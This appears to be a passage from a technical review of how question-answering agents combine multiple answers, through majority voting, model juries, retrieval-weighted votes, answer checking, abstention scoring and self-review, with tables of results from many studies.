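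Liu also notes that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the members differ greatly in ability. If a user knows which model is best, using it alone may be cheaper and more accurate. The jury is most useful when nobody knows which model is best, or when the agent can abstain. On MATH-500, a jury that had to be unanimous declined 15% of the problems. Another version consulted two models first and called the other two only if the first pair disagreed. It matched the full jury's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

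### Teams of models in a quiz

The most direct evidence on trivia comes from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian team quiz game whose questions work like riddles. Kotelnikova and colleagues gave 572 questions from 2025 to six open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, none of which had a search tool. They compared voting with two arrangements in which one model, the captain, chose the final answer. The captain saw only the six answers in the "silent" team, and also saw a short explanation of each in the "talkative" team.

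| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 19.8% | 37.4% | 30.9% |
| Vote, with the captain breaking ties | 40.9% | 43.4% | 42.2% |
| Silent team | 35.7% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Talkative team | 37.1% | 44.2% | 40.3% |

Kotelnikova and colleagues report gains of up to 20 points, but the largest gains compare a team with its weakest member. The best vote beat the best single model by six points, or 34 questions, which is still a substantial improvement on difficult questions. Agreement was also a good guide to accuracy. When all six models gave the same answer, the team with the strongest captain was right more than 80% of the time, and when all six differed it was right less than 25% of the time. The pattern held at each level of difficulty for human teams (easy, medium and hard), so it did not arise just because models agree on easy questions.

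The prompt that Gemini used to group the answers included the correct answer and its accepted variants, a flaw that may have helped the vote. The prompt told Gemini to compare meanings, not to judge correctness, but the extra information could have helped it group every wording of the right answer together while leaving wrong answers separate. An agent facing a new question wouldn't have this advantage.

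A majority can also outvote the one model with the correct answer. One question was about a song by Adriano Celentano whose meaningless words imitate English. Celentano had said the song was about social fragmentation and had mentioned a city, which the models had to name. Four answered New York, one answered Milan, and one correctly answered Babylon, the city in the biblical story of the confusion of languages. A vote would have chosen New York, but the captain recognised the biblical reference and switched to Babylon.

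*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls such a change a rescue, and calls the replacement of a correct majority answer a regression. In the quiz, silent captains made more regressions than rescues. All six scored lower than a vote with the same captain breaking ties, although the leak in the grouping step may account for some of the difference. Explanations helped the strongest captain beat the vote, but only by seven questions. No captain on a talkative team proposed an answer of its own, even though the prompt allowed it. For 59.6% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so all three methods left many correct answers unused.

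### Voting over repeated searches

An agent that searches can also vote, by running the whole search several times and taking the most common answer. Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OfficeQA Pro* on 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. They ran agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 four times each and found gains from voting that they describe as "modest but consistent". Agents with lower scores gained more, apparently because their answers varied more from run to run, so voting could remove more errors.

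These questions suit voting because many answers are exact figures, and calculation errors tend to produce different numbers. But the Treasury often revised its statistics in later bulletins, and the agents frequently stopped at the first plausible figure. If several runs stop at the same outdated figure, the vote confirms it.

*FineVerify* (2026) reports results for majority voting over four runs, with two models and four sets of search questions. Voting raised one model's average from 59.2% to 60.1% and the other's from 71.3% to 73.1%. It helped in six of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other two, but required four times as much searching.

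Often at least one run reaches the correct answer, but the vote doesn't select it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by about half. Majority voting consistently picked a correct answer on fewer tasks than that, and so did asking the model to compare its own runs.

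### Which questions gain from a vote

Workflow-R1 tests a simple vote on the same seven question sets as the full agent. Kong and colleagues had each executor answer every question once with written reasoning, then compared this with self-consistency, which takes a vote over five answers. Neither method used search or any other operator.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B, one answer | Five answers | DeepSeek V3.2, one answer | Five answers |
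|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 22.2% | 24.1% | 33.2% | 29.5% |
| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 21.4% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| HotpotQA | 23.4% | 25.8% | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.6% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| MuSiQue | 7.9% | 8.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| Bamboogle | 48.0% | 44.8% | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Average | 29.8% | 30.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B gains on six sets, by up to 2.4 points, and answers four fewer questions correctly on Bamboogle. DeepSeek V3.2 loses on four sets, including the three largest apart from PopQA. Its drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA is about 430 questions, too many to be explained by the choice of questions. Kong and colleagues don't explain the losses or say how they grouped the answers. The cause could be popular wrong answers, votes for a right answer split among several wordings, or a winning answer that was right but worded in a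 way that failed exact match.

The number of facts needed to answer a question doesn't predict the gain from voting. HotpotQA and MuSiQue both require several facts, yet with DeepSeek V3.2 voting lowers the score on HotpotQA and raises it on MuSiQue. Only PopQA and MuSiQue improve with both models, and neither gains more than 1.4 points. *SSRL* (2025) likewise found only marginal gains from larger votes on six question-answering sets, and suggests that the same wrong answers may recur across samples.

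Mathematics may be gaining more from voting than trivia does because a slip in arithmetic can happen at many points and lead to many different numbers, while several correct methods can lead to the same one. Recalling who directed a film doesn't offer several routes to the answer. If the model associates the film with the wrong director, another sample will often give the same wrong name.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found a similar contrast among agents that discuss a question before voting. On three knowledge tests, a group of three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, scored almost the same as one copy working alone: 53.3% against 53.1%, 32.0% against 32.2%, and 30.5% against 29.9%. On StrategyQA, where the model has to combine facts to reach a yes or no answer, the group scored 58.5% and the single copy 55.5%. On a set of murder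 mysteries, where the model has to reason from clues in the text, the group scored 55.2% and the single copy 29.5%.

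## The view that an answer must be checked against outside evidence

Voting and review add no evidence about an answer when they draw only on a model's memory. If a model has wrongly learned that Patrice Leconte directed *The Accompanist*, it can repeat his name in twenty samples, and a reviewer built on the same model can approve it. A page listing the film's credits would provide evidence of who directed it. On this view, only a source outside the model can show that an answer is true, and an agent that can't find one should abstain.

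A model's memory still has value under this view, because training text is evidence about the world and voting can filter out random errors in recalling it. But voting can't separate a well-learned fact from a well-learned mistake, because both produce agreement. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports results on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. When all the sampled answers to a problem agreed, they were wrong 46.2% of the time.

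### Polling at 25 times the cost

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes models more truthful when no outside check on the answer is available. They put questions with two possible answers to five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each poll of one model used 25 samples, which took 25 times the compute of a single answer. They also combined the five models' votes into polls of 125.

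Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention five benchmarks in their abstract but describe four in the setup and results. They used 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 100 each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ended). They tried five ways of choosing an answer.

| Rule | How it chooses |
|---|---|
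| Majority vote | the answer with the most votes |
| Highest confidence | the answer from the reply that reports the most confidence |
| Confidence-weighted vote | votes count for more if the model reports more confidence |
| Prediction-weighted vote | votes count for more if the model expects other models to agree |
| Surprisingly popular | the answer with more votes than the models predicted |

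The last rule can select the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of voters wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% of voters to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to choose Philadelphia. On average, voters predict that Philadelphia will get 92% of the votes, but it gets only 80%. "Not Philadelphia" gets 20% against a predicted 8%, so it wins.

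None of the five rules improved accuracy consistently. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over 25 answers, at the higher of two randomness settings.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% → 28.7% | 61.1% → 61.0% | not reported | 52.6% → 53.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1% → 11.7% | 74.0% → 79.9% | 62.5% → 38.9% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
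| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7% → 8.7% | 80.1% → 80.0% | 65.0% → 41.2% | 49.3% → 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% → 25.1% | 74.8% → 77.0% | 51.7% → 28.3% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% → 20.2% | 69.9% → 69.9% | 75.6% → 77.1% | 51.8% → 52.1% |

The more elaborate rules were just as erratic. On BoolQ, the prediction-weighted vote raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to 69.9% and lowered GPT-oss-20B's to 66.9%. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, but did no better than chance on the other sets. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute these results to errors that the models share.

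These results are weaker evidence against voting than they look. With 100 questions, the 95% range around each score is up to 10 points either way, so the test could easily miss a gain of two or three points. On Predict-the-Future, single answers were right about half the time, and at 50% a majority vote would not help even if every vote were independent. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are low partly because its makers discarded questions that leading models answered correctly.

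The large drops on Com2Sense are hard to believe. For GPT-oss-20B to fall from 62.5% to 38.9%, the right answer must have averaged at least 39% of the votes on the questions where it lost. The winner of such close votes should often change when the models answer again, but it changed between the two randomness settings in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases, so the two scores may not come from comparable replies.

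Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe questions with two options as the most favourable setting for polling. For trivia, open questions may be more favourable, because the wrong answers can be split among many alternatives. Their experiment shows that agreement doesn't reliably indicate that an answer is true, and that reweighting votes by confidence or expected popularity doesn't fix this, but it doesn't show that voting never helps.

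Denisov-Blanch and colleagues usefully distinguish predicting what others will say from knowing what is true. They asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes to a question. The predictions closely matched the actual vote, but the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to accuracy. A model can predict that most others will choose Philadelphia without knowing that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. The researchers suggest using such predictions to flag risky questions, which the agent would then research or hand to someone else. They expect truthfulness to improve with retrieval, tools or human feedback, with models trained independently of one another, or with checkers trained on externally labelled evidence. In Workflow-R1, Search retrieves outside evidence, but Review uses no retrieval, tools or human feedback.

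### What an auditor can find without a source

Some errors are visible in the reasoning itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built an auditor that arranges several agents' reasoning as a tree, in which steps with the same meaning share a branch. Wherever branches split, the auditor compares the reasoning in each instead of simply choosing the one with more agents.

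On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the correct answer 65.4% of the time. A language model that judged the agents' work without the tree did so 6.7% of the time. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the correct answer 97.3% of the time. In one example, it rejected a solution that had added a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem.

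An auditor can catch the Kate error by rereading the question, but not the Leconte error, because "Patrice Leconte directed *The Accompanist*" doesn't contradict the question or any other step in the reasoning. Errors of recall usually don't create such contradictions, so the case for outside evidence is stronger for trivia than for mathematics. The auditor also can't recover the right answer if no agent has it.

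### Checking a candidate can be cheaper than finding one

An agent has to run more searches to check an answer against outside evidence, but it doesn't have to repeat all its research. One BrowseComp question describes a video game released in 1992 through clues about its series: the first game appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent might have to look through hundreds of series to find the game, but to check a proposed title, it only has to look up whether that title fits the clues.

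Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) call this difference asymmetric verification in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. They measured it by counting the searches that three models made per question.

| Model | BrowseComp, to find | BrowseComp, to check | GAIA, to find | GAIA, to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
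| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The checker is the same search agent with different instructions, so it can look things up, unlike Workflow-R1's Review operator. It receives a proposed answer, searches for evidence that the answer meets the question's conditions, and returns a confidence score. The system can then choose the answer with the highest score, or add up the scores of attempts that gave the same answer.

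Zeng and colleagues compared checking answers with adding more votes on 100 BrowseComp questions. With GLM-4.5, a majority vote over eight attempts scored 35.7%. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised the score to 40.8% and took about 560 more searches. Checking the original eight answers and weighting the vote by the results raised it to 45% and took only about 100 more. Each extra attempt therefore took roughly 23 searches and each check roughly 12, a smaller difference than the table suggests. Much of the saving came from choosing better among existing answers, in addition to using fewer searches per check.

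GLM-4.5's results on BrowseComp show how many right answers voting can discard. In 32 attempts, the model found the right answer at least once on 67% of the questions. The strongest version with a checker scored 54.0%, so checking recovered only part of what voting had missed. GLM-4.5 is a 2025 model, and the best agents now score above 90% on the benchmark. A model that searches well doesn't necessarily check well. Tongyi-DeepResearch, which was trained for long searches, was a poor checker, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers.

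The savings shrink on easier questions. K2 needed almost as many searches to check a GAIA answer as to find one, and on xbench-DeepSearch, another test, Zeng and colleagues left the checker out because checking was about as hard as answering. Many trivia questions are probably like this. An agent answers "Who directed *The Accompanist*?" by looking up the credits, and it checks the answer by looking up the same credits. A question that compares when two directors died is no easier to check, because checking the chosen film requires the same names and dates as choosing it.

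A candidate answer helps more when the question gives an indirect clue. For "Goodbye Pineapple Face", searching for Noriega's name together with the nickname would quickly have tested the controller's first guess.

### Tying votes to retrieved text

An agent that has already run several searches can use the results to weight a vote. A common alternative is to weight each attempt by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, but *Beyond Confidence* shows why this works badly for search agents. A model assigns high probability to words it copies from a document, whether or not the document is relevant. In the typical attempt, 93% of the meaningful words also appeared in the retrieved documents. As a result, this measure of confidence was nearly as high on questions where every attempt failed as on the easiest ones.

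*Beyond Confidence* replaces it with retrieval-grounded voting, which compares the words of each written answer with the documents from the same attempt. The weight of attempt i is

wᵢ = max over d in Dᵢ of |T(Pᵢ) ∩ T(d)| / |T(Pᵢ)|

where Pᵢ is the text of the final answer, including its explanation, and Dᵢ is the set of documents that the attempt retrieved. T turns a text into its set of distinct words, without common ones such as "the". The formula finds the document that contains the largest share of the answer's words and uses that share as the weight. The program then adds up the weights for each answer:

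V(a) = Σ wᵢ over the attempts that gave answer a

The answer with the largest total weight wins. In one example, a question about a film, only one attempt gave the correct title, *Last Christmas*, with a weight of 0.115. Three attempts gave *Crazy Rich Asians*, but none had a weight above 0.028, so their total was at most 0.084. The weighted vote therefore chose *Last Christmas*, although a simple majority would have chosen the wrong film.

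The method needs no further calls to a language model. In one test, Tongyi-DeepResearch made eight attempts at each question in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which the agent searches a fixed collection of documents.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 59.2% |
| Simple majority | 67.3% |
| Attempt with the highest retrieval weight | 69.3% |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 70.0% |
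| Vote weighted by retrieved text | 74.0% |
| Best possible selection | 86.7% |

The last row shows the highest score any voting rule could reach, because it counts a question as correct if any of the eight attempts was correct. Retrieval-grounded voting fell 12.7 points short of it. The main results for the same model and benchmark have lower scores and a much smaller gap: 51.6% for a single attempt, 62.0% for a majority, 71.1% for the weighted vote and 74.2% for the best possible selection. The advantage over a simple majority is similar in both sets of results, but the gaps differ so much that it's unclear how often the method fails to select a correct answer when one is available.

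The gains were smaller for most other systems. Across five models and four benchmarks, the method always beat a simple majority vote, by 0.6 to 10 points and typically by about two. It helped most when only one or two of the eight attempts were correct. On those questions in the main BrowseComp-Plus results, it chose the right answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the confidence-weighted vote.

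In another experiment, correct attempts had an average weight 0.080 higher than wrong ones. When the researchers paired each answer with documents retrieved for a different question, the difference fell to 0.025, so the weight doesn't just reflect answer length. When they swapped documents among attempts at the same question, the difference stayed at 0.080. The weight therefore seems to measure whether the answer matches the material available on the question, more than whether an attempt used its own sources well.

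### Answers with good support that are still wrong

A document can share words with an answer without supporting it. In the main results, at least one attempt was correct on 616 questions, and retrieval-grounded voting chose a wrong answer on 26 of them. In 24 of those cases, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. *Beyond Confidence* calls such answers "well-grounded but wrong".

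One question was about the colour of a missing child's shirt in a 2018 police description. The correct answer, red, came from a single attempt with a weight of 0.109. Six attempts gave other colours but had higher weights, between 0.142 and 0.209, because they had found reports about the same child and repeated many of the details. The formula gave them credit for every matching name and date, although only the colour mattered.

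A better check would test whether a passage supports the specific claim that the child wore a red shirt in that description. *Beyond Confidence* suggests comparing the retrieved passages with the conditions in the question, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues' checker does. The word count could screen all the attempts with little compute, and the checker could then examine only the leading answers.

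Workflow-R1 would gain less from the word count alone, because its final answers are a few words long. When the researchers limited another model, gpt-oss-120b, to a name or short phrase, the typical answer shrank from 254 words to 2. Retrieval-grounded voting then scored 53.3%, the same as the confidence-weighted vote and barely above a simple majority at 52.7%. With so few words, the weight mostly depends on whether the answer appears somewhere in the documents, which was true of 99% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones.

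### When abstaining pays

When an agent finds no good evidence for any answer, whether it should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives the general form of the incentive to guess under exact-match scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score from answering is p, the probability of being right, so abstaining never scores higher. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because a search can fail to produce a convincing answer, and a wrong guess still scores the same as abstaining.

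They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

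| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | abstain |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | answer |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, compares two of the company's models on the original SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Both models would have done better under this rule by abstaining on every question, which scores 0.

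Workflow-R1's exact-match reward is the case with no penalty, where t = 0. Suppose a group of eight well-formatted attempts contains one right guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The advantages, which determine how training changes the controller, would be as follows.

| Attempt | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | +2.65 | +1.44 |
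| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.83 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.98 |

Exact match gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so an agent can only gain by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers would make abstaining more likely on questions like this one. Training on right-or-wrong rewards does appear to discourage abstaining. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that such training sharply reduced abstention in a search agent, even on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead trains search agents with abstention as a permitted final output.

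Simply adding the penalty to Workflow-R1's training would cause two problems. The version with Search answers about 50.7% of questions correctly, so answering all of them would earn an average of −0.97 points. The controller could improve its score at once by never answering, and it might learn to do that before it learned which questions it could answer. Under exact match, the controller would also lose 3 points for answering "William" when the accepted answer is "William scale". Starting with a smaller penalty and marking answers more leniently would reduce both risks.

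The scoring argument supports abstaining when confidence is low, but not whenever outside evidence is missing, as this view requires. DeepSeek V3.2 got 71.4% of TriviaQA questions right when answering from memory with written reasoning, and a strict demand for sources would discard all of those correct answers. Deciding which answers to keep is hard because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found. Search results or a checker's score could provide a better estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

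An agent can also search again before it decides. The controller could have done this in the *Some Like It Hot* attempt before it answered from memory.

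## Does the reviewer know anything the answerer does not?

The Review operator in Workflow-R1 can't search, so it can correct a false fact only if the executor recalls the true one. It can also reject a correct answer, as it did with Manuel Noriega, or replace one wrong identification with another, as it did with Cleophis's husband. Whether reviewing improves an agent depends on how many errors there are to fix, how often the review fixes them, and how often it introduces new ones.

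### The arithmetic of review

Let a be the share of drafts that are right, r the share of wrong drafts that review repairs, and b the share of right drafts that it breaks. The share of right answers after review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and review repairs 30% of the errors and breaks 10% of the right answers. It then repairs 6 drafts and breaks 8, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Review helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab, or equivalently if

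r > b · a/(1 − a)

When 80% of the drafts are right, a reviewer that breaks 10% of the right answers has to repair more than 40% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply as the drafts improve. The table shows how the same reviewer, with r = 30% and b = 10%, changes three sets of 100 drafts.

| Right drafts | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Right after review |
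|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 87 |

If 95 of 100 drafts are right, a reviewer that fixes all five errors will still lower accuracy if it breaks more than five of the right answers, or one in 19. A reviewer that helps a weak agent can therefore hurt a strong one.

The effect could also differ between question sets. Workflow-R1 with Search scores 73.3% on TriviaQA and 21.5% on MuSiQue. If its drafts are right about that often, Review breaks even on TriviaQA when it repairs wrong answers at 2.7 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. On MuSiQue, the break-even ratio is only 0.27. Repairs may be rarer on MuSiQue, though, because the executor is less likely to know the facts.

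### Early tests found more harm than repair

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review and correct its own answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, with no outside help. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that the number of errors GPT-4 repaired can't be determined from these totals. It could have repaired none and broken eight right answers, repaired all nine errors and broken 17, or anything in between. In another version, GPT-4 revised only the answers that the answer key marked as wrong. It couldn't break any right answers, so it must have repaired exactly four errors when the total rose to 195. An agent facing a new question has no answer key, so it can't limit its revisions to wrong answers in this way.

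In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself in general tasks just by being prompted to criticise its own answer. The exceptions were tasks that suit self-correction unusually well, such as those where the model can split an answer into parts and check them one at a time. Correction worked well when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs code. They concluded that the main weakness is in producing the feedback rather than using it.

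Kamoi and colleagues also object to a common way of testing reviewers, in which the reviewer can use a search engine but the answerer cannot. They call this comparison "unfair" because the answerer could have searched too, and any improvement may come from searching rather than reviewing. Workflow-R1 has the opposite arrangement, since only its controller reads the search results.

Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow with other methods, including Self-Refine, which alternates criticism and rewriting. GPT-4o-mini wrote, criticized and revised the answers, with up to three revisions per answer. The scores below are averages of three runs. HotpotQA and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

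| Test | Content | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | linked facts | 68.1 | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| DROP | reading passages and calculating | 68.3 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval | programming | 87.0 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| MBPP | programming | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 92.7 | 92.4 | 89.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 48.6 | 48.8 | 46.1 |

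Self-Refine did worse than a direct answer on four of the six tests and worse than a single call with written reasoning on all six. Its largest loss against a direct answer, 7.3 points, was on HotpotQA, the test closest to trivia. Some of that loss may come from wording, because F1 penalises expanding a name into a sentence. That would still count against the reviewer, since an agent's final answer has to be short.

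### Reviewing from memory and with tools

More recent results are less one-sided. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that rely on the model alone with methods that can also use outside tools or sources. It ran each method with several models on about 100 questions per test. The table shows average accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Method | Outside help | Accuracy | Change |
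|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no | 80.8% | |
| Reflexion without tools | no | 69.5% | −11.2 |
| RCI | no | 79.7% | −1.1 |
| CoVe | no | 83.0% | +2.3 |
| Self-Refine | no | 85.5% | +4.7 |
| RATT | yes | 79.6% | −1.2 |
| RARR | yes | 85.5% | +4.7 |
| Reflexion with tools | yes | 88.0% | +7.2 |

The most useful comparison is between Reflexion with and without tools. Reflexion has a model write comments on a failed attempt before trying again, and it scored 18.5 points higher with tools. Tie and colleagues suggest that Reflexion is designed to depend on tools, and that without them weaker models get stuck on wrong answers. The comparison is therefore a good example of what tools can add, but a poor guide to how much harm is done by other reviewers that rely only on memory.

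Self-Refine gained 4.7 points here and lost 7.3 in AFlow's test of the same question set. The models, prompts and marking rules all differed, so both results could be right. The high starting scores may also matter. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 75.8% without any review, so the models were probably either given the supporting Wikipedia passages, as in the FlowSteer tests, or marked much more leniently. If they had the passages, a reviewer without tools could still reread the evidence, which Workflow-R1's reviewer can't do.

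Tie and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how often two of the methods corrected wrong answers and how often they made right answers wrong. CoVe, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its own draft, corrected 52.1% of the wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. RARR, which looks for evidence and edits the draft to fit it, corrected 51.3% and made 4.5% wrong. They conclude that both methods correct errors effectively with few misjudgments.

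These results look less impressive under the formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usual accuracy on HotpotQA was 88.3%. At that level, for every 100 answers, CoVe would correct 6.1 wrong ones and make 5.9 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.2 points. RARR would correct 6.0 and make 4.0 wrong, a net gain of 2.0 points. The two methods correct nearly the same number of errors, but RARR gains more because it makes fewer right answers wrong.

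### A model's own errors and a fresh context

A reviewer may also miss an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was part of the model's own unfinished reply, and in the other it was in the user's message. The "blind spot" measures how much worse the model does when the error seems to be its own:

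blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

In Tsui's tests, mostly on arithmetic and mathematics problems, 14 open models with no special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to correct an error in their own replies than the same error in a user's message. At that rate, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a reply that changes course. Models trained to reason at length see many such examples, so the average may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

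The planted errors included simple slips on trivial questions, faulty steps in longer calculations and real mistakes from model-written solutions. In a separate test, Tsui took mathematical and factual mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own replies and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If 80% of drafts were right and the models repaired every error they caught, reviewing would improve accuracy only if it made fewer than about 1.1% to 2.7% of the right drafts wrong. Presenting a known error as someone else's therefore makes it easier for a model to notice, but models still miss most natural errors, probably in many cases because they don't know the right answer.

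*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tried the simplest way to take advantage of this, which is to review the finished work in a new session that doesn't contain the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and the test version of each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors.

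| Review | What the reviewer could read | F1 | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | the work only | 28.6% | 48% |
| Same session | the work and the whole conversation | 27.1% | 50% |
| New session with the request | the work and the original request | 23.8% | 41% |
| Second review in the same session | everything, including the earlier review | 21.7% | 40% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance. For factual errors, the kind that matters in trivia, it had no advantage over a single review. An earlier version of the study reported a clear advantage over both, but Song withdrew the broader claim after finding that one run's results could not be traced to genuine model output and that the ranking changed between runs.

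Workflow-R1 already uses something like a fresh context, because Review receives only the question and the draft. That may reduce any tendency to defend earlier work, but it also removes the search results, which are the best grounds for accepting an unfamiliar answer.

### A favourable case from mathematics

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, report much larger gains from self-correction. In their method, the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites every attempt, criticises it and corrects it. A vote among the eight revised answers then decides the result. On the 500 problems in MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 29.4% with a plain vote to 58.0%.

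The criticism accounted for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. When Bilal and colleagues let the model rewrite its solutions without it, the score was still 55.6%. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 2.6 points, from 79.0% to 81.6%, and scored 80.4% without the criticism.

The comparison with voting also uses unequal amounts of computation. Each of the eight attempts takes 13 calls, one for the initial answer and three in each of four rounds. That makes 104 calls in all, against eight for the plain vote. More votes might not have closed such a large gap in results, but the test doesn't show what other uses of the same computation could have achieved.

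The result shows that a second pass can help a model use abilities it failed to use in the first. In mathematics, the model can redo a calculation and find the error. Rewriting an answer about *The Accompanist* four times would help only if the model had learned the director's name but failed to produce it at first.

### When the controller resists good feedback

A reviewer with the right information is useful only if the agent acts on its feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer and wrote feedback that didn't reveal it. The model could try again up to ten times. The tests included samples from TriviaQA and PopQA.

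Accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts, then levelled off below what the researchers estimated good use of the feedback would achieve. They used another model to help sort the errors that remained after ten rounds, and its labels agreed with human labels 96% of the time. For Claude 3.7 on TriviaQA, they attributed 72.4% of the remaining errors to resistance to clear and accurate feedback and 25.0% to faults in the feedback itself. They found no sign that confidence in the first answer or familiarity with the subject explained the resistance. Making the model avoid names it had already tried improved the results, but accuracy still fell short of the estimate.

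"Resistance" may be a misleading word for some of the trivia errors. A hint that the director isn't Patrice Leconte can be clear, but a model that has never learned the name Claude Miller can't use it to reach the right answer. The experiment also gave feedback only on wrong answers, so b was zero by design and accuracy could not fall. It measures how well models use help when they need it, but does not measure the risk that a reviewer will make a model abandon a right answer.

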